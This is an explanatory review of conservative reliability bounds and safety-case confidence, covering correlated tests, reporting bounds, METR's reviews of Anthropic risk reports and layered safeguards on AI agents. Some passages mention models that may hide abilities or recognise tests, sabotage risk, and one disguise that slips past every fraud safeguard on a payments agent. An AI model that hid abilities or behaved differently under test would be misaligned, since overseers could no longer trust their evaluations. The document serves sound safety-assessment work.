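### Tests that may not be independent

The reductions from clean testing are valid only if the new tests are sound. If the assessor's 1% doubt is about the oracle, another 50 demands judged by the same oracle do little to reduce it. The same is true if all the tests are easy in the same way. In both cases the results are not independent, because whatever lets the system pass one test also lets it pass the next.

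Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for dependence between tests. Their model has one extra quantity, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If it is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so the whole series amounts to a single test. A system with a pfd of 0.0001 would then have a 99.99% chance of showing no failures, however many demands it received.

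A simplified example shows the effect. An assessor wants to know whether a pfd is below 0.0001, and considers three possibilities:

- a 90% chance that the pfd is 0.00001 and the tests are independent
- a 9% chance that the pfd is 0.001 and the tests are independent
- a 1% chance that the pfd is 0.0002 and the whole series amounts to one test.

| Clean demands | Belief that the pfd is below 0.0001 |
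| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 98.8% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 500,000 | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

At first, failure-free demands rule out the bad system, and belief in the claim rises. But even the good system should fail about ten times in a million demands. A million failure-free demands are much easier to explain if the tests can't detect failures, so that possibility, initially given a 1% chance, eventually becomes the more likely explanation. Under the usual assumption of independence, the same record would make the assessor practically certain of the claim.

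Salako and Zhao prove that, in their model, worst-case belief eventually falls towards zero if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation, meaning that successes tend to follow successes. In their plots for assessors who give it 5%, worst-case belief first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then peaks and declines. The stronger the assessor's initial belief in the system, the longer worst-case belief stays close to its value under independence. Negative correlation, where successes and failures tend to alternate, makes almost no difference if the record contains no failures.

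Belief in a fault-free system prevents the collapse here too. If the 90% in the example were the assessor's belief that the system has no faults, their belief in the claim would rise to 98.9% and stay there. It would not reach 99%, because a perfect system and a test that never detects a failure both produce clean results.

A very small doubt about an assumption can raise the bound greatly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example with 100,000 tests, none of which fail, of software that can't be fault-free. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent gets a 99% bound of 0.000047. One who sees a 0.35% chance of any positive correlation gets a bound of 0.1, about 2,000 times higher, because the worst case makes that correlation as strong as possible. Both calculations use a worst-case prior, but the smaller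 bound is conservative only for someone with no doubt about independence.

A few failures can help support the claim, because they show that the oracle can detect failures and that the series doesn't amount to a single test. If a long run without failures follows, belief in the claim can eventually approach certainty, but this takes many more tests than an assessor who trusted that the tests were independent would require.

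### Detail missing from the record

Incomplete records can also make a cautious calculation too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider software that checks an automated vehicle's planned movements and decides whether to intervene. The software can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should, and a log may count these errors without recording which kind each one was.

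If the software makes no errors, the missing detail makes no difference. But suppose it makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. With the coarse log, the worst-case calculation requires about 10 billion further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. With a log that records the kind of error, it requires about 10 trillion. Good software might almost never make that particular kind of error, so a single instance is strong evidence against it, but the coarse log leaves out the information needed to include this in the calculation.

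An assessor who has only the coarse log can still get a cautious answer by repeating the calculation for every possible split of the errors between the two kinds and using the lowest confidence. The general problem is harder to fix, because a worst case covers only the priors that one model and one set of evidence allow. A different model of the same system may give a worse answer, as Popov found when he treated a vehicle's driving conditions separately.

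### Are the discounts too severe?

Bishop and colleagues call their own formula too conservative to be practical without test results. Others might make the same complaint about *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, where the number of test demands rose tenfold when Salako and Muhammad replaced the uniform prior with three probabilities taken from it. They reply that the method is only as conservative as the assessor's limited statements make it. If the assessor states probabilities for more and narrower ranges of pfd, the worst case moves towards the ordinary Bayesian answer.

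This reply helps an assessor who knows more than they have said. Someone who finds 0.011 absurd for a well-tested system presumably believes that the system wouldn't fail every time, and can say so and give reasons. The reply is less helpful to an assessor who has no evidence for more detailed statements, because adding them just to get a lower figure would bring back the unsupported beliefs that the method is meant to keep out.

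The choice of ranges can also matter more than it should. In that comparison, the assessor states the probability that the pfd lies above some boundary. Moving the boundary from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduces the required number of clean demands only from about 47,000 to about 40,000. But if the boundary is above roughly 0.0002, no number of successes after a single failure would be enough to support the claim. An assessor could easily choose such a boundary without realising this.

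Nobody needs to believe the worst-case prior. Its value of z changes with the length of the test, so an assessor couldn't have held that exact belief beforehand. The bound limits how doubtful a person with the stated beliefs could reasonably be. Reading it as an estimate of the failure rate is a mistake, as it is with any upper bound.

Another objection, which is partly right, is that the inputs are invented. Nobody can measure a 1% chance that an argument is unsound, and a calculation that starts from such a number may look more exact than it is. But leaving the doubt out is equivalent to setting it at zero, which is usually harder to defend than 1%. Assessors also have some evidence to draw on. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. Structured methods for interviewing experts also make their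 reasons easier to check, though they can't guarantee that the resulting number is right.

All of these authors recommend or use sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other defensible inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. Sometimes it changes little. In Bishop and colleagues' example, the usable figure after 1,000 clean demands is 0.00054 with 90% prior belief and 0.00050 with 99%, although the two figures differed by a factor of ten before the test. The calculation that requires 3.88 billion miles after one death assumes that no vehicle could have a fatality rate below one in 10^15 miles. If that floor is raised a thousandfold, to one in 10^12, the requirement is still about 2.2 billion miles.

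In other cases the result depends on the invented number. The bound of 0.000047 is useless to a regulator who can't rule out a 0.35% chance that the tests were correlated, and another 100,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't help. It would be better to test the doubtful assumption itself. To check an oracle, for example, engineers could feed it 299 outputs that they know to be wrong. If it detects all 299, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of errors of that kind.

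## Reporting a bound and how loose it may be

Most people who rely on a bound did not calculate it, so they can't tell whether a claim such as "harm in at most one conversation in 1,000" comes from thousands of random tests or one engineer's guess. For this reason, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) argue in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* that a number always needs a separate account of how strong the knowledge behind it is.

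### A specimen report

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. It will accept an assistant only if at most one conversation in 1,000 contains advice that could seriously harm the customer. The developer's report might look like this (the figures are invented for this example).

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | Probability of advice that could seriously harm the customer |
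| Unit of exposure | One conversation, of any length |
| Direction and bound | Upper bound of 0.00078 |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided, for all three attempts together |
| Evidence | 2 harmful conversations in a random sample of 10,000 from a pilot |
| Best estimate | 0.0002, with a 95% lower bound of 0.000036 |
| Assumption: pharmacists recognise harmful advice | They found 94 of 100 errors planted in other conversations |
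| Assumption: later use resembles the pilot | The pilot covered 12 shops, in English only |
| Assumption: conversations are independent | No customer appears twice in the sample |
| Assumption: the assistant stays the same | The developer has frozen the model and its instructions |
| What would void the bound | A new model, new instructions, another language, or four harmful conversations in a monthly sample of 1,000 |
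| Attempts | Three versions, with 9, 6 and 2 harmful conversations in 10,000 each; only the last met the criterion |

The unit matters because readers can easily mistake it. If conversations average five replies, someone who took the per-conversation figure of 0.00078 as a rate per reply would overstate the risk per conversation about fivefold.

Reporting the best estimate alongside the bound keeps readers from treating the bound as a forecast. In 100,000 conversations, the expected number of harmful ones is at most 78 according to the bound, and 20 according to the best estimate.

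The number of attempts listed in the table affects the bound itself. If the developer had tested only the last version, the bound would be 0.00063. It tested three, so it calculated each bound at 98.3% confidence to keep the chance that any of them is wrong to at most 5%. The best estimate may still be a little low, because the developer stopped at the first version that passed.

Hafver and colleagues would accept an assumption with little evidence behind it if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it fails and respond. The pharmacy can keep the model frozen and block conversations in other languages. But it can't make its pharmacists notice every subtle error, so the assumption that they will needs better evidence.

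Hafver and colleagues mark each claim in a safety argument as true, false or uncertain, and one uncertain claim is enough to make the conclusion uncertain. In their example, software finds cracks in photographs about as often as experts looking at the same photographs. Experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the software matches an inspection remains uncertain, however precise the test result. The rule identifies the uncertain claim but not how much it affects the conclusion. A report can give a recalculated bound as well as the label.

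The decision-maker also needs to know what nobody has understood. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers record what they don't understand and whether it matters, and check that each simplification is "true enough" for the decision. For example, treating all seriously harmful advice as equally harmful may be true enough for the pharmacy's criterion but not for an insurer who has to estimate payouts.

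### Gauging looseness

A lower bound on the same risk limits how loose the upper bound can be. In the specimen, the upper bound is about 22 times the lower one, so if both are correct, the upper bound is at most about 22 times the true probability. After a test with no failures, the lower bound is zero and the comparison sets no limit.

It also helps to ask whether the bound is attainable. The 4% bound on the warehouse robot's chance of hitting a shelf is nearly attainable, because a robot that slips rarely but badly could have almost that chance. But the bound is far too high for a robot with normally distributed errors. An attainable bound can therefore be extremely loose for a particular system, and tightening it requires more evidence about that system.

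Recalculating the bound without one of its assumptions shows how much the bound depends on it. If the pharmacists missed half of all harmful conversations, the specimen's bound would rise to about 0.0016. If 2% of later conversations were in other languages and the assistant gave harmful advice in all of them, it would rise to about 0.021. In either case, the bound would no longer meet the criterion. The second case is extreme, but blocking other languages would take little effort and would remove the larger of the two increases.

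A developer can also test the method on systems whose true failure rates are known. For example, it could apply the method to early test data from 50 older systems with long service records. At most two or three of the 95% bounds should be too low. If 12 are too low, some assumption often fails. If the bounds are typically 30 times the true rate, a new bound is probably loose by a similar factor, provided the new system resembles the old ones.

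For a catastrophe that has never happened, it may be impossible to run any of these checks. The developer should then report that the looseness is unknown. The true probability could be a millionth of the bound, or it could be above the bound if an assumption is false. A reader can do little with such a bound except compare it with a criterion.

### Reporting every attempt

Suppose 20 systems sit exactly at the limit, and each goes through a test at 95% confidence. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is

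1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

If only the developers whose systems pass publish their results, readers will see properly conducted tests but not the failures. With 20 systems, testing each at 99.75% confidence reduces the chance of at least one lucky pass to about 5%. For a limit of 0.001, each system then needs 5,989 clean trials instead of 2,995. This correction requires knowing how many attempts were made.

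The failures also help a reader to interpret a pass. Suppose a regulator receives results for 100 systems, of which 20 are so safe that they nearly always pass and 80 are right at the limit. About 24 will pass, four of them by luck. A regulator who saw only the 24 passes could not work out that one in six was due to luck.

Testing the same system in a different way also counts as an attempt. A developer might try several sets of prompts, scoring rules or definitions of harm, and report the combination with the lowest bound. Because these attempts overlap, 20 of them create fewer chances of a lucky pass than 20 separate systems would, but more than a single attempt would. Recording the test plan before the test starts makes it much harder to leave attempts out.

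### The dispute over conservative figures

Regulators disagree about whether to use conservative figures. In the 1980s, the EPA made a cautious assumption at nearly every step of a cancer risk estimate, and usually gave its decision-makers only the resulting upper bound. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), argued that this practice distorts priorities and may increase total risk.

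Their main complaint is that the caution is uneven. If every estimate were ten times too high, the risks would still be in the right order. But suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and the agency overstates the risk of A by a factor of 2 and that of B by a factor of 10. B then appears 2.5 times as dangerous as A. If the two are competing pesticides and the agency bans B, farmers will use more of A and more people will get cancer.

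Something similar nearly happened with leaded petrol. When the EPA proposed a tighter limit on lead, critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the benzene risk from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual concentration, assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had documented at or near current levels, and it left out adult women entirely. The comparison therefore favoured keeping the lead. The EPA went ahead with the limit anyway, partly because even its cautious estimate for benzene from service stations was under four cancer cases a year.

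Nichols and Zeckhauser want assessors to report a range of estimates with a probability for each, and regulators to act on the average. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the average is about 2 in 100,000. They also show how a cautious estimate can lead someone to the more dangerous option. One chemical has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 per year of exposure. Another is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Someone comparing worst cases would choose the first chemical, because the second's worst case is ten times higher. But the second's average risk is 1 in 20,000, so a person exposed to it is half as likely to get cancer.

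In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* (1989), Finkel accepted that uneven caution distorts comparisons, but denied that the official figures were generally too high. Assessors often left out indirect exposures, such as breathing chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower. They also assumed that people vary no more in susceptibility than laboratory-bred rats do. Scientists had reliable data from both animals and humans for about two dozen substances, and one group found that cautious extrapolation from the animal data agreed fairly well, on average, with the human results.

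Finkel gives the example of methylene chloride, a solvent for which the EPA had lowered its risk estimate by a factor of 9. According to a separate analysis of the uncertainty, an estimate with only a 5% chance of being too low would have been 1.5 times the original figure, or more than 13 times the EPA's new one.

As with the twelve experts who judged a nuclear safety function, a few very high possibilities can pull up the average risk, sometimes above the upper bound. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* calculates this for beliefs that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With a standard error of a factor of 10 in either direction, the average risk is 14 times the middle estimate and the 90% upper limit is 19 times that estimate. With a factor of 25, the average about equals the 95% upper limit. With a factor of 30, it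 exceeds that limit, so a regulator who used the limit would underestimate the expected harm. Nichols and Zeckhauser were therefore wrong to write, without qualification, that an expected value is lower than an upper bound.

But Finkel's evidence doesn't refute their complaint about priorities, because estimates that are right on average can still be ten times too high for one substance and ten times too low for another. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* concludes that conservatism protects people under some reasonable assumptions and not under others.

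The two sides largely agree on what to report. Finkel also wants assessors to describe all the possible values of a risk, with their probabilities, instead of giving single figures. He warns that such analyses are expensive and that interested parties can subtly manipulate them.

### What AI developers disclose

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and control catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

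All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. Several companies also judge their own risk relative to their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. Without a stated limit, a deployer or regulator can't tell whether even a perfectly reported bound is low enough. The scores cover companies' written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, which may partly explain the low scores.

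Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign must include such a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. For example, testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, or users may find ways around a safeguard. Developers must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so two developers with the same evidence could choose very different ones.

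Risk reports on particular models contain more detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misaligned models into eight main claims, whose headings use terms such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "low". Its limitations section shows readers which assumptions might fail by raising the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. But one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%, and neither can compare it with a numerical criterion.

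Describing a probability in words may still be more honest than giving a number when nobody has a sound way to calculate one. Hafver and colleagues warn that numerical probabilities can suggest more precision than the knowledge behind them supports. A developer could avoid implying either a sound calculation or too much precision by giving a wide range and stating that it comes from judgement alone.

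A report can define when its claim lapses by specifying which future models the claim covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" in an earlier report and extended that assessment to future models within a specified scope.

AI developers do not currently make safety cases for their models available, which is a further problem for companies that build products on these models. Barrett and colleagues studied a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write safety-critical code. A safety case for the underlying model would help the company make its own.

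### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR reported that it could not establish an upper bound from these results. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Because METR reported the failed attempt, readers can see that this conclusion is a judgement and not a measured limit.

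METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence.

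In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This is an upper bound on a speed-up rather than on a probability. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Readers of the public version saw the limit, but not how close the estimate was to it or that Anthropic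 thought the true figure could plausibly exceed it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with access to internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

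That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including models from all developers gives 1.4, which is outside the interval. A reader who saw only the 95% interval would wrongly conclude that the data nearly rule out anything below 1.5.

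Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose the existence of the redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning that relies on it and have to trust METR's judgement.

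Readers of a review need to know what evidence the reviewers saw as well as what the company removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access METR had for its November assessment.

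### Tesla's data in Europe

The public knows much less about a driver-assistance system that is already on European roads. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay strict attention. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that RDW won't explain how it evaluated the system or why it judged the system safe. RDW says disclosure would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed RDW for confidentiality since late 2024.

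Reuters had earlier reported that Tesla gave several European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW replied that it had not relied on the figures and had done its own "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads, but it did not specify how it measured safety. Independent testing by a regulator is a safeguard, and RDW, unlike METR, can refuse approval. But RDW has published only its verdict, while METR published an estimate, an interval and a description of what was missing. Experts in European vehicle-safety law told Reuters that RDW is withholding far too much.

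Some of the missing information would reveal little about Tesla's technology. RDW could publish the distance driven, the road conditions, the number of times a driver had to intervene to prevent a crash, and an upper bound on the rate of such interventions. For example, if there were five in 100,000 km, the 95% upper bound would be about one intervention per 9,500 km. A buyer would learn from this figure how closely the driver has to watch the software.

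## Combining several bounds

A safety case usually depends on several claims. The developer's report on the pharmacy assistant, for example, listed four assumptions. An assessor who is 95% sure of each could be from 80% to 95% sure that all four hold, depending on how often they fail together.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several rules for such calculations in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and checking safety cases. They use "confidence" to mean an assessor's degree of belief in a claim, and "doubt" to mean 1 minus that. The table applies the rules to three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

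| How the claims relate | Rule | Confidence in the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All must hold, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All must hold, each building on the last | Multiply each confidence given the earlier claims (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76.1% |
| All support one conclusion, dependence unknown | Take the highest confidence | At least 90% |
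| All support one conclusion, independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk (50%, 30%, 20%) | Take the weighted sum | 86.5% |

The same three numbers can therefore justify almost complete confidence or little more than an even chance.

### When every claim must hold

If a conclusion needs every claim, it is in doubt whenever at least one claim is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate doubts d₁ to dₙ, so

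confidence in all the claims ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

This is a Fréchet bound. It requires no assumption about how the claims depend on one another, and it is exact when no two claims are ever false together. With four doubts of 5%, it gives at least 80% confidence that all four claims are true. If the claims are independent, the confidences multiply to 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so assuming independence gains very little when the doubts are this small.

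The rule also applies to confidence levels, as with the 20 detection rates of the car that brakes by camera. Suppose three tests show, each at 95% confidence, that the yearly probabilities of three kinds of accident are below 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. Then the yearly probability of at least one of these accidents is below 0.006, at a confidence level of at least 85%.

Many small doubts can add up to a large one. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the warnings that a code-checking program produces for people to review. They suggest that 10 unresolved warnings might be acceptable but 100 might not. If each carries a 0.1% doubt, 10 warnings leave a total doubt of at most 1%, but 100 could leave as much as 10%.

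Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both rules on part of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. A developer can't test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The argument therefore relies on detecting any new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days. It divides this into three claims:

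- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety case ceasing to hold.

This fragment has seven components that could be wrong: the evidence for each of the three claims, a supporting condition for each claim (for instance, that a rehearsed shutdown resembles a real one), and the condition for combining the claims. To be 95% sure of the seven-day limit, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. The doubt allowed per component is 5%/7, or 0.71%, if doubts are added, and 0.73% if confidences are multiplied. If the whole safety case had 70 such components, each would need about 99.93% confidence.

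Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find even 99.3% very hard to reach, particularly for claims about future events. With invented confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% for the three claims, the product is 22% and the Fréchet lower bound is zero.

Only the product rule assumes independence, though Barrett and colleagues state that both rules do. They also point out that the three claims are probably not independent, since the same staff and budget may support monitoring, updating and shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the product is still exact here because each claim describes what happens once the previous step has succeeded. This holds if the assessor estimated each confidence assuming that the previous step had succeeded.

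The 22% figure is the confidence that the developer meets all three deadlines. The developer could miss a deadline and still meet the seven-day limit, for example if detection took two days and the update took four. Confidence that it meets the seven-day limit may therefore be higher.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their method

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences at every step of an argument. They no longer recommend this for general use, because confidence fell at each step and was always very low by the top-level claim, largely regardless of the argument.

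The old rules could penalise a developer for gathering more evidence. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence in a claim, and a separate analysis gives 90% confidence in the same claim. Multiplying the two gives 85.5%, so the developer could have claimed higher confidence by leaving out the analysis. The multiplication is wrong because the conclusion doesn't depend on both pieces of evidence being right.

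Under the new method, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and deal with any objections. They then choose a rule for each step according to how its claims support the conclusion. If the claims depend on each other in ways too complicated for any of the rules, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which claims affect which others, with a probability for each combination. For example, a mistake in a specification can make both the program and its test oracle wrong in the same way, so the program still passes its tests. A network can include that link only if an assessor has noticed it.

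### Different evidence for one claim

When several lines of evidence support one claim and fail independently, the combined doubt is the product of the separate doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which is code that should never run but that a fault might activate. Testing leaves a 5% doubt, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, leaves 10%. If the two fail independently, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

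The assessor may doubt that the testing and the static analysis are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by the assessor's confidence in independence. If that confidence is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though a favourable static analysis is no reason to believe the claim less. The result is lower because the multiplication in effect counts the claim as false whenever the evidence is dependent.

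Bloomfield and Rushby give a better floor elsewhere in the same report. No matter how the two lines of evidence overlap, the combined confidence is at least the higher of the two individual confidences, here 95%. An assessor who is 90% sure of independence, and uses this floor for the remaining 10%, gets 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

Dependence can matter much more than it does in this example. Two lines of evidence that each give 49% confidence give 74% together if they are independent. The combined figure could be 49% if they rule out exactly the same problems, or 98% if they rule out entirely different ones. At high confidence this range looks narrower, but the remaining doubt can still vary widely. If each line of evidence gives 99.9% confidence, the combined doubt is one in a million if they are independent and could be one in a thousand if they aren't.

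Multiplying doubts can also count the same belief twice. Suppose an assessor was already 90% sure of a claim because the developers had a good record, and was still 90% sure after seeing the static analysis. The analysis has added nothing, yet multiplying by the remaining 10% doubt would cut the doubt from testing tenfold. Each confidence should reflect only what that line of evidence shows, without the assessor's prior belief.

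*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) calculates how much a second line of evidence helps when both lines rest on uncertain assumptions. In the paper's example, a test gives 90% confidence in a claim if the test's assumptions are true, and the assessor is 90% sure they are, so the test alone supports at least 81% confidence. A second test of the same quality rests on different assumptions.

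| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from both tests |
| --- | --- |
| 10% (they fail only together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

Total confidence never exceeds 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat two sound tests as no better than one. It rises to 98.1% if the second line of evidence is instead a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. This figure assumes that the assessor is 90% sure the specification is right and that the assumptions behind the two lines of evidence are independent.

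Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is seldom a reasonable assumption. If engineers discover that their tests did not resemble real use, they may have misunderstood the system's purpose more generally, and the specification may be wrong too. Even physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, although many different groups were measuring them.

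### Claims about separate hazards

For claims that cover separate parts of the risk, Bloomfield and Rushby weight each confidence by its share of the risk. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. The confidences are 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted sum is

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%.

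Multiplying by 99% confidence that the division is complete and has no overlaps gives 89.6%.

The weighted sum suits a question about a single occasion, such as whether the system will cope with the next hazard it meets. Each weight is then the chance that the next hazard is of that kind. Confidence that every hazard is under control is a different quantity. It can't exceed 80%, the lowest of the three confidences, and may be as low as 65% by the Fréchet bound. A regulator who requires control of every hazard should use the rules for claims that must all hold.

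### Layered safeguards on an AI agent

Developers often put several safeguards around an AI agent. The right rule for combining their bounds depends on whether the safeguards do different jobs or back each other up.

Bensalem and colleagues describe safeguards with different functions, using the example of a care-home robot directed by a language model. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies. Another checks that current conditions, such as the lighting in a corridor, are ones the robot is approved for. A third limits its speed and force as it moves. No layer can replace another, so all three must work.

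If the three layers have illustrative chances of working of 95%, 90% and 92%, the Fréchet lower bound on the chance that all three work is 77%, and the product is 78.7%. The chance is higher if the early checks remove plans that would have caused trouble later. For example, if the second layer works 94% of the time when the first has worked, and the third works 96% of the time when both have worked, the chance that all three work is 85.7%.

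Strong layers can't make up for a weak one in this arrangement. If the second layer works only 75% of the time, the Fréchet bound falls to 62%, and improving the other two to 99% raises it only to 73%.

One language model may run several of the layers, so a single flaw can disable them all. When every layer has to work, multiplying their probabilities then gives too low a figure, because failures that coincide affect fewer occasions than failures that occur separately. If the robot's layers failed together as often as possible, all three would work 90% of the time.

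Shared flaws have the opposite effect on safeguards that back each other up. Suppose an agent manages a company's payments, and three safeguards check every transfer for fraud. Each safeguard misses 5% of fraudulent transfers, and a fraudulent transfer goes through only if all three miss it.

| Assumption about the safeguards | Share of fraudulent transfers that all three miss |
| --- | --- |
| They fail independently | 0.0125% |
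| One disguise, used in 1% of fraudulent transfers, defeats all three, and otherwise they fail independently | About 1% |
| None | Up to 5% |

This one disguise raises the failure rate about eightyfold. A fourth safeguard that misses the same disguise would barely help, and an attacker who discovered the disguise would use it every time. Without evidence about how often the safeguards fail together, the developer can't claim a lower failure rate for three safeguards than for one.

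Developers can test for this dependence by giving the second safeguard only the fraudulent transfers that the first one missed. If the first misses 50 of 1,000 and the second misses 20 of those 50, the second's miss rate on those transfers is 40%, not 5%. Together they miss 2% of the 1,000, eight times the 0.25% expected if they were independent. Developers can also test all the safeguards together, but supporting a bound of 0.0125% this way would require about 24,000 fraudulent transfers without a miss.

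Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models for different layers, or basing the last layer on a model of the robot's motion that shares nothing with the language model. They warn that leading language models learn from much of the same data, so different models may still fail together.

### Margins that compound

Engineers often calculate a risk by multiplying several uncertain factors, such as how often a fault occurs, how often someone is nearby, and how often that person is hurt. A cautious engineer might use the 95th percentile for each factor, a value with a 5% chance of being too low. The product of these three values can be far more cautious than the engineer intended.

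Suppose the factors are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that each logarithm has standard deviation σ. The 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645σ above its median on the logarithmic scale, so multiplying the three percentiles gives a value 3 × 1.645σ above the median of the product. But independent errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the product is only √3 × σ. The calculated value is therefore

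3 × 1.645 / √3 = 2.85

standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile. The chance that the true product is higher is about 0.2%, not 5%.

If the 95th percentile of each of the three factors is 10 times its median, the engineer's figure is 1,000 times the median of the product, while the product's 95th percentile is only about 54 times that median. With ten factors, the chance of exceeding the engineer's figure would be about one in ten million. A risk estimate with a cautious assumption at nearly every step, like those of the EPA in the 1980s, can therefore end up far above any plausible value.

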